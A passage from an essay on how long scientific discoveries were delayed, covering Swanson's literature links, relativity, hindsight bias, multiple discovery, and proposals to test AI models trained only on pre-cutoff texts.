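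Swanson's first example, from 1986, concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. For example, one fatty acid in fish oil makes blood less viscous, and doctors had reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's. Someone could have read all 59 articles in a few days, but it was hard to know which ones to choose.

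Two years later, doctors at Albany Medical College reported a trial in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989). Swanson (1989) presented it as support for his method in a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. The doctors gave 32 patients either 12 fish-oil capsules a day or the same number of olive-oil capsules. After six weeks, the patients on fish oil could bear the cold for a median of 46.5 minutes before blood stopped flowing in the test finger, up from 31.3. The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, which has no other disease behind it. The doctors could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of the 11 primary patients on fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. They give a p-value of 0.05 for that difference, but a standard exact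 test on such small numbers gives about 0.16, so it is fairly weak evidence.

The trial also suggests that connecting the findings sooner would have saved little time. Its summary does not mention Swanson and bases the treatment on these fatty acids' effects on blood vessels. Joel Kremer had already tested changes in dietary fat in patients with rheumatoid arthritis in 1985. The Albany doctors may well have reached the idea on their own, at most a year or two after Swanson. Interest in fish oil and blood dates mainly from Danish studies of Greenland Inuit in the 1970s, so even the best reader could have made the connection only about a decade sooner.

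### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson proposed that a shortage of magnesium might contribute to migraine, and he listed eleven indirect connections. Two of them were:

- Magnesium inhibits spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that crosses the surface of the brain, and researchers suspected that this wave plays a part in migraine.
- Researchers used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, and other researchers had linked epilepsy with migraine.

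By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or some benefit from supplements. One of the first reports, *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989), describes scans that found low magnesium in patients' brains during an attack. Blood tests gave inconsistent results until doctors in New York used a new electrode that detects only magnesium ions. They found low levels in 42% of patients during an attack, although total magnesium in the blood was normal. The electrode helped test the link between magnesium and migraine, but a reader could have guessed at the link without it.

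Two German trials published in 1996 had different results on whether magnesium tablets prevent attacks. In one, with 81 patients, attacks became 42% less frequent on magnesium and 16% less frequent on placebo. In the other, with 69 patients and a different magnesium salt, 10 patients improved in each group. The New York Headache Center helped to develop magnesium treatment, and its *Magnesium and migraines* (2015) recommends that every migraine sufferer try it and attributes the weaker results from tablets to poor absorption. *Magnesium in headache* (2011), a review chapter, treats magnesium's role in migraine as well established and includes spreading depression among the mechanisms. Swanson's guess has held up fairly well, though the benefit of tablets seems modest.

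### How many of these links are false

Swanson and Smalheiser describe seven connections, two of which other researchers had supported by 1996. The rest were suggestions for further work. They do not count the candidates they discarded, so their work gives no rate of false links. Swanson expected many, and in *Response* (1989) he advises readers to "make a lot of guesses then get rid of those that are wrong".

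As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose medicine has 10,000 topics and each connects directly to 50 others. One disease then has 50 × 50 = 2,500 two-step paths, which end at about 2,200 different topics. If ten of those topics can help with the disease, that is one in 220. Finding a two-step path to a topic therefore gives only about 2.2 bits of evidence that it can help, because such paths exclude less than four-fifths of the 10,000 topics.

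*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Small and Garfield, 1989) suggests looking for longer chains and accepts that this would produce more hypotheses. In the example, three steps give 125,000 paths, or about twelve for every topic in medicine. Nearly every topic is then connected to every other, so a path between two topics is not evidence of a meaningful link.

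Several paths between the same two topics are better evidence than one. Swanson's eleven for magnesium are probably less impressive than they sound, though, because magnesium takes part in hundreds of chemical reactions in the body and so is likely to have many paths to most diseases.

The published findings may also be misleading. Another of the seven examples offered new explanations for reports that women who took oestrogen after the menopause had less Alzheimer's disease. In 2003 a trial of about 4,500 women aged 65 or over found 40 cases of probable dementia among those on oestrogen and progestin, and 21 among those on placebo. The women who chose to take hormones in the earlier studies may have been healthier to begin with. A reasoner that only reads articles has trouble discovering this kind of mistake, however well it connects them.

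### The symmetry in Maxwell's equations

Physicists and mathematicians have also failed to connect findings. In *Missed Opportunities*, a lecture to mathematicians, Dyson (1972) describes a case of his own. While playing with number theory as a hobby, he found a family of elegant formulas that worked only for certain numbers, including 3, 8, 10, 14, 15, 21 and 24. He could not explain the list. He had met the same numbers many times as a physicist, because they are the sizes of the basic building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, but he did not make the connection. The mathematician Ian Macdonald found it while he and Dyson were at the same institute and their daughters were in the same school class.

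His more important claim is that mathematicians could have found special relativity in the nineteenth century if they had studied Maxwell's equations, published in 1865, as closely as their predecessors had studied Newton's. The argument takes only school algebra:

1. Someone sends out a flash of light, which after a time t has travelled a distance x = ct.
2. In Newton's mechanics, an observer who moves at speed u in the same direction uses x′ = x − ut and t′ = t. For this observer the flash has travelled (c − u)t, so light moves at c − u.
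3. In empty space, Maxwell's equations, with their fixed speed c, keep the same form for a moving observer only if the observer uses

x′ = β(x − ut), t′ = β(t − ux/c²), where β = 1/√(1 − u²/c²)

4. Putting x = ct into these gives x′ = β(c − u)t and t′ = β(c − u)t/c. Dividing one by the other gives c again, so both observers measure the same speed of light.

If the speed of light, c, were infinite, the rules of special relativity would become Newton's. In 1908 Minkowski pointed out that the relativistic rules are also simpler in a technical sense. Under Newton's rules, changes of speed form a separate family that mathematicians can split off from rotations. Under the relativistic rules, two changes of speed in different directions combine into a change of speed and a rotation, so nothing splits off. Minkowski thought a mathematician might have guessed from this alone that nature follows the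 relativistic rules with a very large c. The guess could have come up to 40 years before Einstein's 1905 paper.

But Minkowski described his own remark as "staircase-wit", the clever reply that comes to mind too late. Other people's work supports his modesty. In 1887 the German physicist Woldemar Voigt asked which changes of coordinates leave the equation for a light wave the same, and found rules that differ from the ones above only by a scale factor. Lorentz had the exact rules by 1904, but he treated t′ as a convenience for calculation, not as the time a moving clock would show. At least two physicists therefore had the symmetry, or nearly had it, without the idea that time itself could depend on motion.

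The symmetry was also harder to see in 1865 than it is now. Maxwell wrote 20 equations in 20 unknowns, which Oliver Heaviside reduced to four in the 1880s. *Maxwell and Einstein* notes that it took many years to reach the form in which the symmetry is obvious. Dyson reports that most physicists considered the theory speculative until Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves, which Dyson dates to 1885 and most historians to 1887 or 1888. In an 1870 lecture, Maxwell praised the rival German theories and introduced his own as "another theory of electricity which I prefer". A mathematician who rebuilt mechanics around the symmetry in 1870 would have been relying on one of several competing theories, with no experiment to check the result. Even at the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres a second, β differs from 1 by only five parts in a billion. Counting from Hertz's demonstration, the discovery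 could have come about 17 years earlier than it did, not 40.

Dyson also claims that somebody in 1908 could have extended Minkowski's argument to predict the expansion of the universe, 20 years before Edwin Hubble observed it. The rules for space and time are themselves a limiting case of a still simpler set, which describes an expanding universe. But Dyson concedes in a footnote to the lecture that this simpler set comes in two forms, and that in the second, distant objects pull together instead of flying apart. A mathematician relying on elegance alone would have had no way to choose between them.

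### Premature discoveries

Scientists sometimes know about a finding and still make nothing of it. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called such a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge.

His main example is Oswald Avery, who showed in 1944 that DNA can pass a trait from one bacterium to another. Most biologists then believed that DNA repeated the same four units in a fixed order and so could not carry genetic information. At a 1950 symposium marking the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave Avery's work more than a passing mention, and he doubted that the DNA was pure. By then Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units vary between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus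 infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA goes in and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Within months, geneticists accepted that DNA carries genetic information.

The delay from 1944 to 1952 therefore looks more like a case of missing data than it first seems. Someone in 1944 could have questioned the evidence that DNA's four bases repeat in a fixed pattern, but answering that question required measuring the bases accurately. Chargaff did so with paper chromatography, a technique that dates from 1944.

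Stent's account of Avery's reception is in doubt. Joshua Lederberg disputed it in *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery, MacLeod and McCarty*, which he submitted to Scientific American but the magazine did not publish. Lederberg's own career is a counterexample. Zuckerman and Lederberg recall that he heard about Avery's work as a student and promptly read the paper. It made him more interested in how bacteria reproduce, and he discovered bacterial sex in 1946, so at least one geneticist was able to build on Avery's work within two years.

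Stent gives two other cases. Gregor Mendel reported his laws of inheritance in 1865, but biologists took them up only in 1900, after they had seen chromosomes divide and become used to statistics. Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solids between 1914 and 1916. Leading scientists rejected it because it seemed to conflict with the new electrical picture of matter, and others rediscovered it only in the 1950s. Polanyi himself thought the mistake was unavoidable, because scientists need a shared view of how nature works and have to presume that evidence against it is wrong.

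This defence depends on how many such claims are false. Stent's example from his own time was a series of reports that researchers could transfer a memory to an animal by injecting it with tissue from a trained one. Neurophysiologists mostly ignored these reports, and the effect turned out to be largely impossible to reproduce. According to the description of Hook's *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, Stent thought it appropriate to ignore premature claims because scientists would otherwise face "vast numbers of false leads". A reasoner with much more time could check more of these claims, but would usually need a laboratory.

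### Papers that nobody cited for decades

Individual stories cannot show how common neglect is. Citations give a rough measure, and papers that go almost unnoticed for years and then become popular have the nickname "Sleeping Beauties". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored 22,379,244 papers from the natural and social sciences. They draw a straight line from the citations a paper gets in its first year to those it gets in its best year, t_m years later. If c_t is the number of citations in year t and ℓ_t is the height of the line, the score is

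B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed from t = 0 to t = t_m

If a paper has no citations for 50 years and then 100 in one year, the line from its starting count to its peak rises by two citations a year. Its score is 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2,450, which would rank it 14th among all the papers scored. If it had instead received five citations a year before the peak, its score would be about 466. That would still place it in the top 1,000, although a paper cited five times every year is not unknown.

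Some of the highest scores belong to these papers. The reasons in the last column are likely ones, not findings of the study.

| Paper | Published | Citations took off | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Pearson on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | Computers and large data sets |
| Herbert Freundlich on how substances in solution stick to surfaces | 1906 | 2002 | Research on cleaning polluted water |
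| Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 | Quantum computing and cryptography |
| William Hummers and Richard Offeman on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 | The isolation of graphene in 2004 |

Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is common, because the scores vary continuously, with no gap between ordinary papers and extreme ones. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* reports an earlier estimate by Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield that only 1.3 papers in 10,000 are neglected at first and highly cited later. The two results are reasonably compatible, since a continuous scale has no natural point at which neglect begins. Among the top 1,000 papers in the 2015 study, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields, which supports Swanson's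 view that specialisation hides useful work.

However, a paper that is rarely cited for many years seldom indicates a delayed discovery. Chemists who wanted graphite oxide could look up the recipe at any time after 1958, but few wanted it before graphene. The study also leaves out papers that nobody ever cited, which made up 36% of the 35,174,034 papers in its database. Any finding that scientists are still overlooking is probably in that group.

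The Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen paper is a better example of a finding that could have led to a discovery sooner. In 1964 John Bell used its argument to prove that quantum mechanics makes predictions no theory can match if its particles have fixed properties and cannot influence each other faster than light. His proof takes a few pages of algebra, and physicists had all the quantum mechanics it needs by 1935. Someone reasoning without new experiments could therefore have found it up to 29 years earlier, although testing the predictions required better optics and electronics.

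### AI systems that search the literature

Language models can now look for connections across far more articles than Swanson could. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents, built on its Gemini model, that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question his group had answered in work not yet published.

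Penadés's group asked Google's AI co-scientist why almost identical cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria, turn up in very different species. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage to get into the next cell, and a phage usually infects only a few species. The group had already found that the shells can pick up tails from many kinds of phage, and that the tail determines which species they enter. Within two days the co-scientist produced the same explanation and ranked it first among its hypotheses.

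Press reports compared the system's two days with the group's decade of work. The comparison is misleading because the group spent much of its time on experiments, while the system did none, and because most of the answer was already in print. In 2023 the group had published its finding that cf-PICIs spread by taking tails from phages, and the system had that paper. Microbiologists had known for decades that the tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can infect. Combining these two facts gives the hypothesis in one step, just as Swanson connected fish oil to Raynaud's. The step was still useful, and Penadés has said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved his group years.

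The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a website that lists them and marks which ones are open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions, and Weil deleted his post.

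The claim was wrong, but the finds were real and are good examples of what Swanson was looking for. Mathematicians had solved ten problems posed by a famous colleague, and the person who keeps the list did not know. In early 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through about 700 problems that the site marked as open. They settled 13, eight by finding a solution in the literature and five with proofs that seemed to be new. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned that a model may reproduce a proof from its training data without anyone recognising the source, so some of the five may also have been published already.

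## How long the delays were once hindsight is removed

The age of the Erdős problems was a poor guide to their difficulty, and the length of other delays can also mislead. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit went unexplained for 56 years, from 1859 to 1915, but for decades of that time nobody was likely to find the explanation. People who now call the delay long already know the explanation, and they chose this anomaly because it led to a discovery. Historians can correct for these distortions, but only roughly.

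### Where to start the clock

The simplest correction is to measure the delay from when the last prerequisite became available, rather than from when someone first observed the effect. General relativity drew on Minkowski's geometry of space and time, which dates from 1908. Measured this way, the delay was seven years instead of 56.

Counting the delay from Minkowski's geometry is too kind to the scientists of the time, because that geometry was itself an idea, and a better reasoner might have had it sooner. A fairer count traces each idea back through the ideas it depended on until it reaches a measurement. For general relativity, this leads back through special relativity to Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887, 28 years before the theory was completed in 1915.

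| Discovery | Since the first record | Since the last prerequisite | Since the last needed measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity, 1915 | 56 years (1859) | 7 years (1908) | 28 years (1887) |
| Theory of Brownian motion, 1905 | 78 years (1827) | 18 years (1887) | About 55 years (1850) |
| Plate tectonics, about 1967 | 371 years (1596) | 1 year (1966) | 1 year (1966) |
| CRISPR as an immune system, 2007 | 20 years (1987) | 4 years (2003) | 4 years (2003) |

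The two clocks agree for plate tectonics and CRISPR, where data came last, but disagree for the two theories in physics, where ideas came last. The 1850 in the Brownian row refers to James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces, which were probably the last measurements the kinetic theory needed. Someone starting from those measurements would also have had to invent the kinetic theory, so 55 years is an upper limit on the delay. A delay of 35 years, counted from about 1870, when Langevin's route was already available, seems more realistic.

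Both clocks depend on a list of what the discovery required, and people usually base such lists on the route scientists actually took. Dyson, for example, thought mathematicians could have discovered relativity soon after 1865, which would make the 1887 experiment unnecessary. The clocks also suit passive reasoners better than active ones, who can request new experiments. An active reasoner could have asked for the CRISPR immunity experiment in the early 1990s, without waiting for the databases of 2003.

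### Discoveries that people made twice

If a discovery had been easy to make for fifty years, it would be odd for two people to make it independently in the same month. Simultaneous discoveries therefore give some idea of how soon discoveries are made once they become possible.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person. According to Kelly, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the invention of the steamboat and at least six to that of the electric railway, and concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 cases. He noted that multiple discovery had itself been discovered repeatedly since the early nineteenth century.

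A list of ties does not show how often ties happen. In the 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples in a tree. On average, about 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, 184 get two, 61 get three and 19 get more. The psychologist Dean Simonton later argued that real multiple discoveries follow roughly this pattern, with pairs far more common than triples, so chance could explain much of it. If discovery worked this way, 42% of the discoveries people made would be ties, yet they would still miss more than a third of those available.

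Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often researchers make the same discovery independently. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, this happens to about 2.5% of projects by the time they end. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, and these records show that two teams worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes between 1998 and 2014 over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the patents from a comparable period.

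Major inventions have much higher rates of multiple invention. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia list of historic inventions. More than one person had made a serious attempt or described a workable design in 105 cases, and more than one had succeeded or come close in 72. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. Potter's count is fairly generous, because he generally accepted claims in the literature that efforts were independent.

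### From ties to waiting times

A simple model turns these rates into waiting times. Suppose that once a discovery becomes possible, people make it at a constant average rate of λ times a year. The chance that a second person makes it independently within w years of the first is then

f = 1 − e^(−λw), which gives λ = −ln(1 − f)/w.

If discoverers appear at a constant rate of λ a year, the first takes 1/λ years to appear on average, and the second takes just as long to follow. The gap between the two can therefore be used to estimate the wait for the first. If 30% of discoveries are made a second time within two years, λ is −ln(0.7)/2 ≈ 0.18 a year and the average wait is about 5.6 years.

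| Kind of discovery | Share made twice | Within | Average wait | Chance that nobody makes it in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 2 years | 5.6 years | 3% |
| Important papers, a rate Clancy supposes | 10% | 1 year | 9.5 years | 12% |
| Potter's inventions, with successes or near-successes | 38% | 10 years (assumed) | 21 years | 39% |
| Ordinary papers | 2.5% | 1 year | About 40 years | 60% |
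| Patents, Clancy's upper estimate | 8% | 10 years | 120 years | 85% |

The waits are shorter for ideas that people recognize as important, because more people look for them. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter doubts that the risk is large, since his list also includes such inventions, but he did not count them separately.

In this model, the rates of different workers add up, so a reasoner as productive as the rest of the field combined would cut an average wait of 5.6 years to 2.8. Even an infinitely fast reasoner would save only 5.6 years on average, because it could not start before the discovery became possible.

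But discoveries often depend on earlier ones. After 1887, general relativity still needed five more ideas, from the tensor calculus to the field equations. Five steps in sequence, at 5.6 years each, take 28 years, the exact wait from 1887 to 1915. The match is largely luck, since the 30% was only an example and mathematicians were developing the tensor calculus for their own reasons. Still, a wait of decades can occur without any single idea being badly overdue, and a reasoner that was quicker at every step would save most of the 28 years.

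### Why ties can mislead

The model's most serious weakness is that it can't count discoveries that haven't been made. Suppose there are 100 possible discoveries, of which 50 are easy, with an average wait of two years, and 50 are hard, with an average wait of a century. After 20 years, people have made nearly all the easy ones and about nine of the hard ones. A second person makes about 54% of those 59 discoveries within two years of the first, so the formula gives an average wait of 2.6 years. The true average for all 100 is 51 years, so a historian who studied only the 59 would greatly underestimate the delays.

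An opposite error makes the estimated waits too long. People usually stop looking for a discovery once somebody publishes it, so ties are rarer than they would otherwise be. Wars reduce this problem by keeping scientists apart. Clancy reports that after 1914, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Mathematicians need few instruments, so the Americans were probably missing ideas or interest, not data. It is less clear how much this mattered, since access to Soviet work after 1990 did not obviously improve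 American mathematics as a whole.

Some ties are also less independent than they seem. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, explains that the concept is meant to convey how much scientists depend on a community that keeps exchanging ideas. For example, Hilbert submitted a paper on the equations of general relativity on 20 November 1915, and Einstein presented his final version five days later. But Einstein had lectured on his draft theory in Göttingen that summer, and the two men wrote to each other throughout November. In 1997 three historians reported that the surviving proofs of Hilbert's paper, from December 1915, differ in important ways from the version he published in 1916. Part of a page of the proofs is missing, so people still argue about what he had in November. Either way, Hilbert started from Einstein's statement of the problem. His near-tie suggests that a first-rate mathematician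 could manage the last step in about five months once somebody had explained what to look for, but it is not evidence that anyone else would have thought to look for it.

The assumption of a constant rate of discovery fails badly for Brownian motion. Sutherland, Einstein and Smoluchowski reached the theory within about three years of each other, which suggests a rate of around one discovery a year. At that rate, the chance of nobody finding the theory in the 35 years after 1870 would be e^(−35), or effectively zero. So the rate must have risen sharply around 1900, when more people became interested in testing the kinetic theory. Near-simultaneous discoveries can show when people began to care about a problem, which may be long after they could have solved it.

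Anaesthesia has a similar history. The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, and a doctor and two dentists in the United States separately introduced anaesthesia between 1842 and 1846. Marginal Revolution lists general anaesthesia among the inventions that came very late, along with the stethoscope and reinforced concrete, although on a list of multiple discoveries it would seem to have come as soon as it was possible. The aeroplane is more typical. Engines with enough power for their weight arrived around 1880, powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

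The bicycle probably took longer to develop than it needed to. In 1817 the German inventor Karl von Drais built a two-wheeler that riders pushed along with their feet. Pedals became common only in the 1860s, although the crank was centuries old. Roots of Progress suggests that a late invention needs explaining only if it was technically possible and had a market. Early cyclists had heavy machines and bad roads, so part of that half-century may not count as delay. A list of simultaneous inventions would not reveal the remaining delay.

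### What people think they would have known

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, then estimated the same probabilities based on the information in the passage.

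| Outcome | Average estimate without being told | Average estimate after being told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Only the British victory really happened, but students who were told a false ending also found it more predictable. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when it had been reported to them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This roughly doubled its odds, about the same effect as one extra bit of evidence.

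The reported ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.78 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Mercury's orbit may likewise seem more important in hindsight, because we now know that Einstein's theory explained it.

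Fischhoff then told 80 other students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than people who did not know. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered. Those who knew the outcome overestimated the uninformed students' ratings of it by 8.7 points. Telling people to ignore what they knew therefore removed very little of the effect, which is a problem for any historian trying to imagine what people knew in 1890.

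Later researchers have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures:

- Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations.
- Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12.
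- A 2024 study found no significant difference either. Like the Brazilian one, it also looked at symptoms of depression, so the two may overlap.

Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment closer to the historian's situation, in which people judged the results of scientific studies after learning them. FORRT lists the effect as 0.40, with 608 people. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 earlier studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. The bias is probably real but smaller than Fischhoff's original figures suggest.

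One bit is still a reasonable correction. Suppose a historian thinks there was an even chance that a good physicist of 1880 would have doubted the ether. A one-bit correction halves the odds, which lowers the chance to one in three. The right correction may well be larger, because Fischhoff's students learned the outcome from a single sentence, whereas a modern physicist has spent years learning relativity. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence. A historian can also check which explanations people wrote down at the time and how seriously they took each.

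### Anomalies that led nowhere

Mercury's perihelion was one of several anomalies. Newcomb's 1895 study of the four inner planets found that the plane of Venus's orbit was turning about 10 arcseconds a century too fast, and that Mars's perihelion was moving about 8 arcseconds a century too fast. The excess for Venus was about 3.5 times its standard error, and the excess for Mars was a little over twice its standard error. General relativity predicts no extra turning of the plane of Venus's orbit and only 1.4 arcseconds a century for Mars's perihelion. Both anomalies faded as astronomers improved their observations and calculations.

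In 1915, Einstein's theory explained fewer of Newcomb's anomalies than Seeliger's dust did, and a reasoner who trusted Newcomb's error estimates would have counted this against Einstein. If dust could have moved Venus's node by anything between −100 and +100 arcseconds, Newcomb's figure favours dust by about four bits. On a similar calculation, Mercury's orbit favoured general relativity by about 5.6 bits. Even a better reasoner would have drawn the wrong conclusion from Venus unless it had some reason to doubt the observations.

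The Moon also strayed from its calculated position, by several arcseconds over some decades. Newcomb noted this in 1878 and suspected that the Earth, which astronomers used as their clock, was turning unevenly. If so, every body in the sky should stray at the same time, in proportion to its speed. If the Earth falls 20 seconds behind, the Moon appears 11 arcseconds ahead of its predicted place, Mercury about 3.4 arcseconds ahead in its orbit round the Sun, and the Sun 0.8 arcseconds ahead. In 1939 the British astronomer Harold Spencer Jones showed that the Sun, Mercury and Venus deviated in these proportions. The delay was 61 years, slightly longer than Mercury's, and the explanation required no change to the law of gravity.

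Newton's law faced at least seven anomalies, including the earlier ones in the motions of the Moon's perigee, Jupiter and Saturn, and Uranus. Only Mercury's required a new law. An estimate of headroom based on Mercury alone leaves out the work of deciding which anomalies to take seriously, and a reasoner of the time might have spent years on Venus.

### Lucky theorists and old evidence

Theorists go through a similar selection, because people remember the ones who got there first. Yudkowsky calls this a "priority bias" in *Einstein's Speed*, though he doesn't think Einstein was merely lucky, since Einstein was right several times in a row. He also guesses that one person in a million has the raw ability to be such a genius, which meant at least six thousand people in 2008. A reader asked what percentage of the scientists who used Einstein's method had been right, but nobody seems to know.

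In a small sample from 1911 to 1913, Max Abraham, Gustav Mie, Nordström and Einstein all tried to combine gravity with the new physics, relying mainly on general principles, and in 1913 all four had the wrong theory. In 1867 William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) proposed that atoms were whirlpools in the ether. Physicists admired the idea and worked on it for about twenty years before most of them gave it up, and in 1903 Michelson still thought it "ought to be true even if it is not". Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that never worked. A better reasoner would presumably fail less often, but we can't tell how much less from the successes alone.

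Even a correct theory raises a puzzle about how much support it gets from facts that everyone already knew. The philosopher Clark Glymour described it in 1980. Bayes's rule for the probability of a theory T after evidence E is

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

By 1915, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit precesses 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian gravity predicts, so the probability of this evidence, P(E), was practically 1. If general relativity (T) implies E, then P(E | T) is also 1, and Bayes' rule gives P(T | E) = P(T). The old measurement therefore seems to provide no support for general relativity, although most physicists regard it as some of the best evidence for the theory. The same problem applies to all the evidence a passive reasoner uses, because all of it is old.

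One reply is to ask how likely the evidence would have seemed to someone who had never heard of it, which is how the estimate of 5.6 bits for Mercury was made. But nobody can say what Einstein would have believed without Mercury, because he had been thinking about it since 1907. Another reply is that Einstein did learn something new in November 1915, when he found that his equations gave the figure for Mercury without any adjustment. That would explain why a figure he had known for at least eight years could give him heart palpitations.

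## Tests on AI models trained only on older texts

Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome when he asked them to, and historians probably can't either. A language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, might avoid this problem if researchers train it only on texts from before a certain date, since those texts don't include later outcomes. Researchers can then test whether the model finds something that people discovered after that date.

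In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind for artificial general intelligence: train a system on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Elon Musk thought the test was too demanding. Einstein was an extreme exception among humans, so in Musk's view a machine that passed would be a superintelligence. That objection matters for defining general intelligence, but it doesn't affect the question of headroom, which is about reasoners much better than people.

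The choice of cut-off date is a bigger problem. Physicists already had the main prerequisites of general relativity by 1911, so a system that passed the test with that cut-off would have reached the theory only four years early. Detecting a longer delay would require repeating the test with earlier cut-offs to find the earliest one at which the system still succeeds. Success with a cut-off of 1890, just after Eötvös's measurement, would mean the theory could have been found 25 years earlier than it was.

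### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three other researchers proposed a more detailed version, which they call the Einstein Test. It has four steps:

1. The developers describe their system's design and training to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The system may learn only from this collection.
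3. The testers tell the system which problems scientists of the time were stuck on. They have to avoid stressing facts that only hindsight shows to be important.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for a measurement that someone could have made at the time, they give it the result. If the instruments of the time could not do it, they say so. The system may then design its own method, and the experts have to see that somebody carries it out.

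The run ends when the system reports that it has finished, keeps giving a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

Testers could separate missing data from missing ideas by running the same system with and without the research assistants. If it found the theory without their help, the necessary data were already on record. If it succeeded only with their help, the record was incomplete, but someone at the time could have worked out what was missing and collected it. For Brownian motion, the system might ask an assistant to track a single grain.

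However, the assistants' answers could easily be more accurate than the results available at the time. An expert today would presumably give the correct displacement of a grain, so the system would not encounter a misleading result like Victor Henri's.

If the committee picks only breakthroughs, a system that knows it is taking the Einstein Test can infer that there is a new theory to find. No astronomer in 1890 knew that explaining Mercury's orbit would take a new theory. The testers could prevent that inference by mixing in anomalies that led to no new theory, such as Newcomb's figure for the plane of Venus's orbit, where a good reasoner should leave the law of gravity unchanged. Benrimoh, Harel and their colleagues leave open how many breakthroughs a system should have to reproduce, and they expect that keeping later knowledge out of the collection will be a significant challenge.

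### A model that stops at 1900

The attempts so far have been much simpler. In 2026 Michael Hla trained a model called GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

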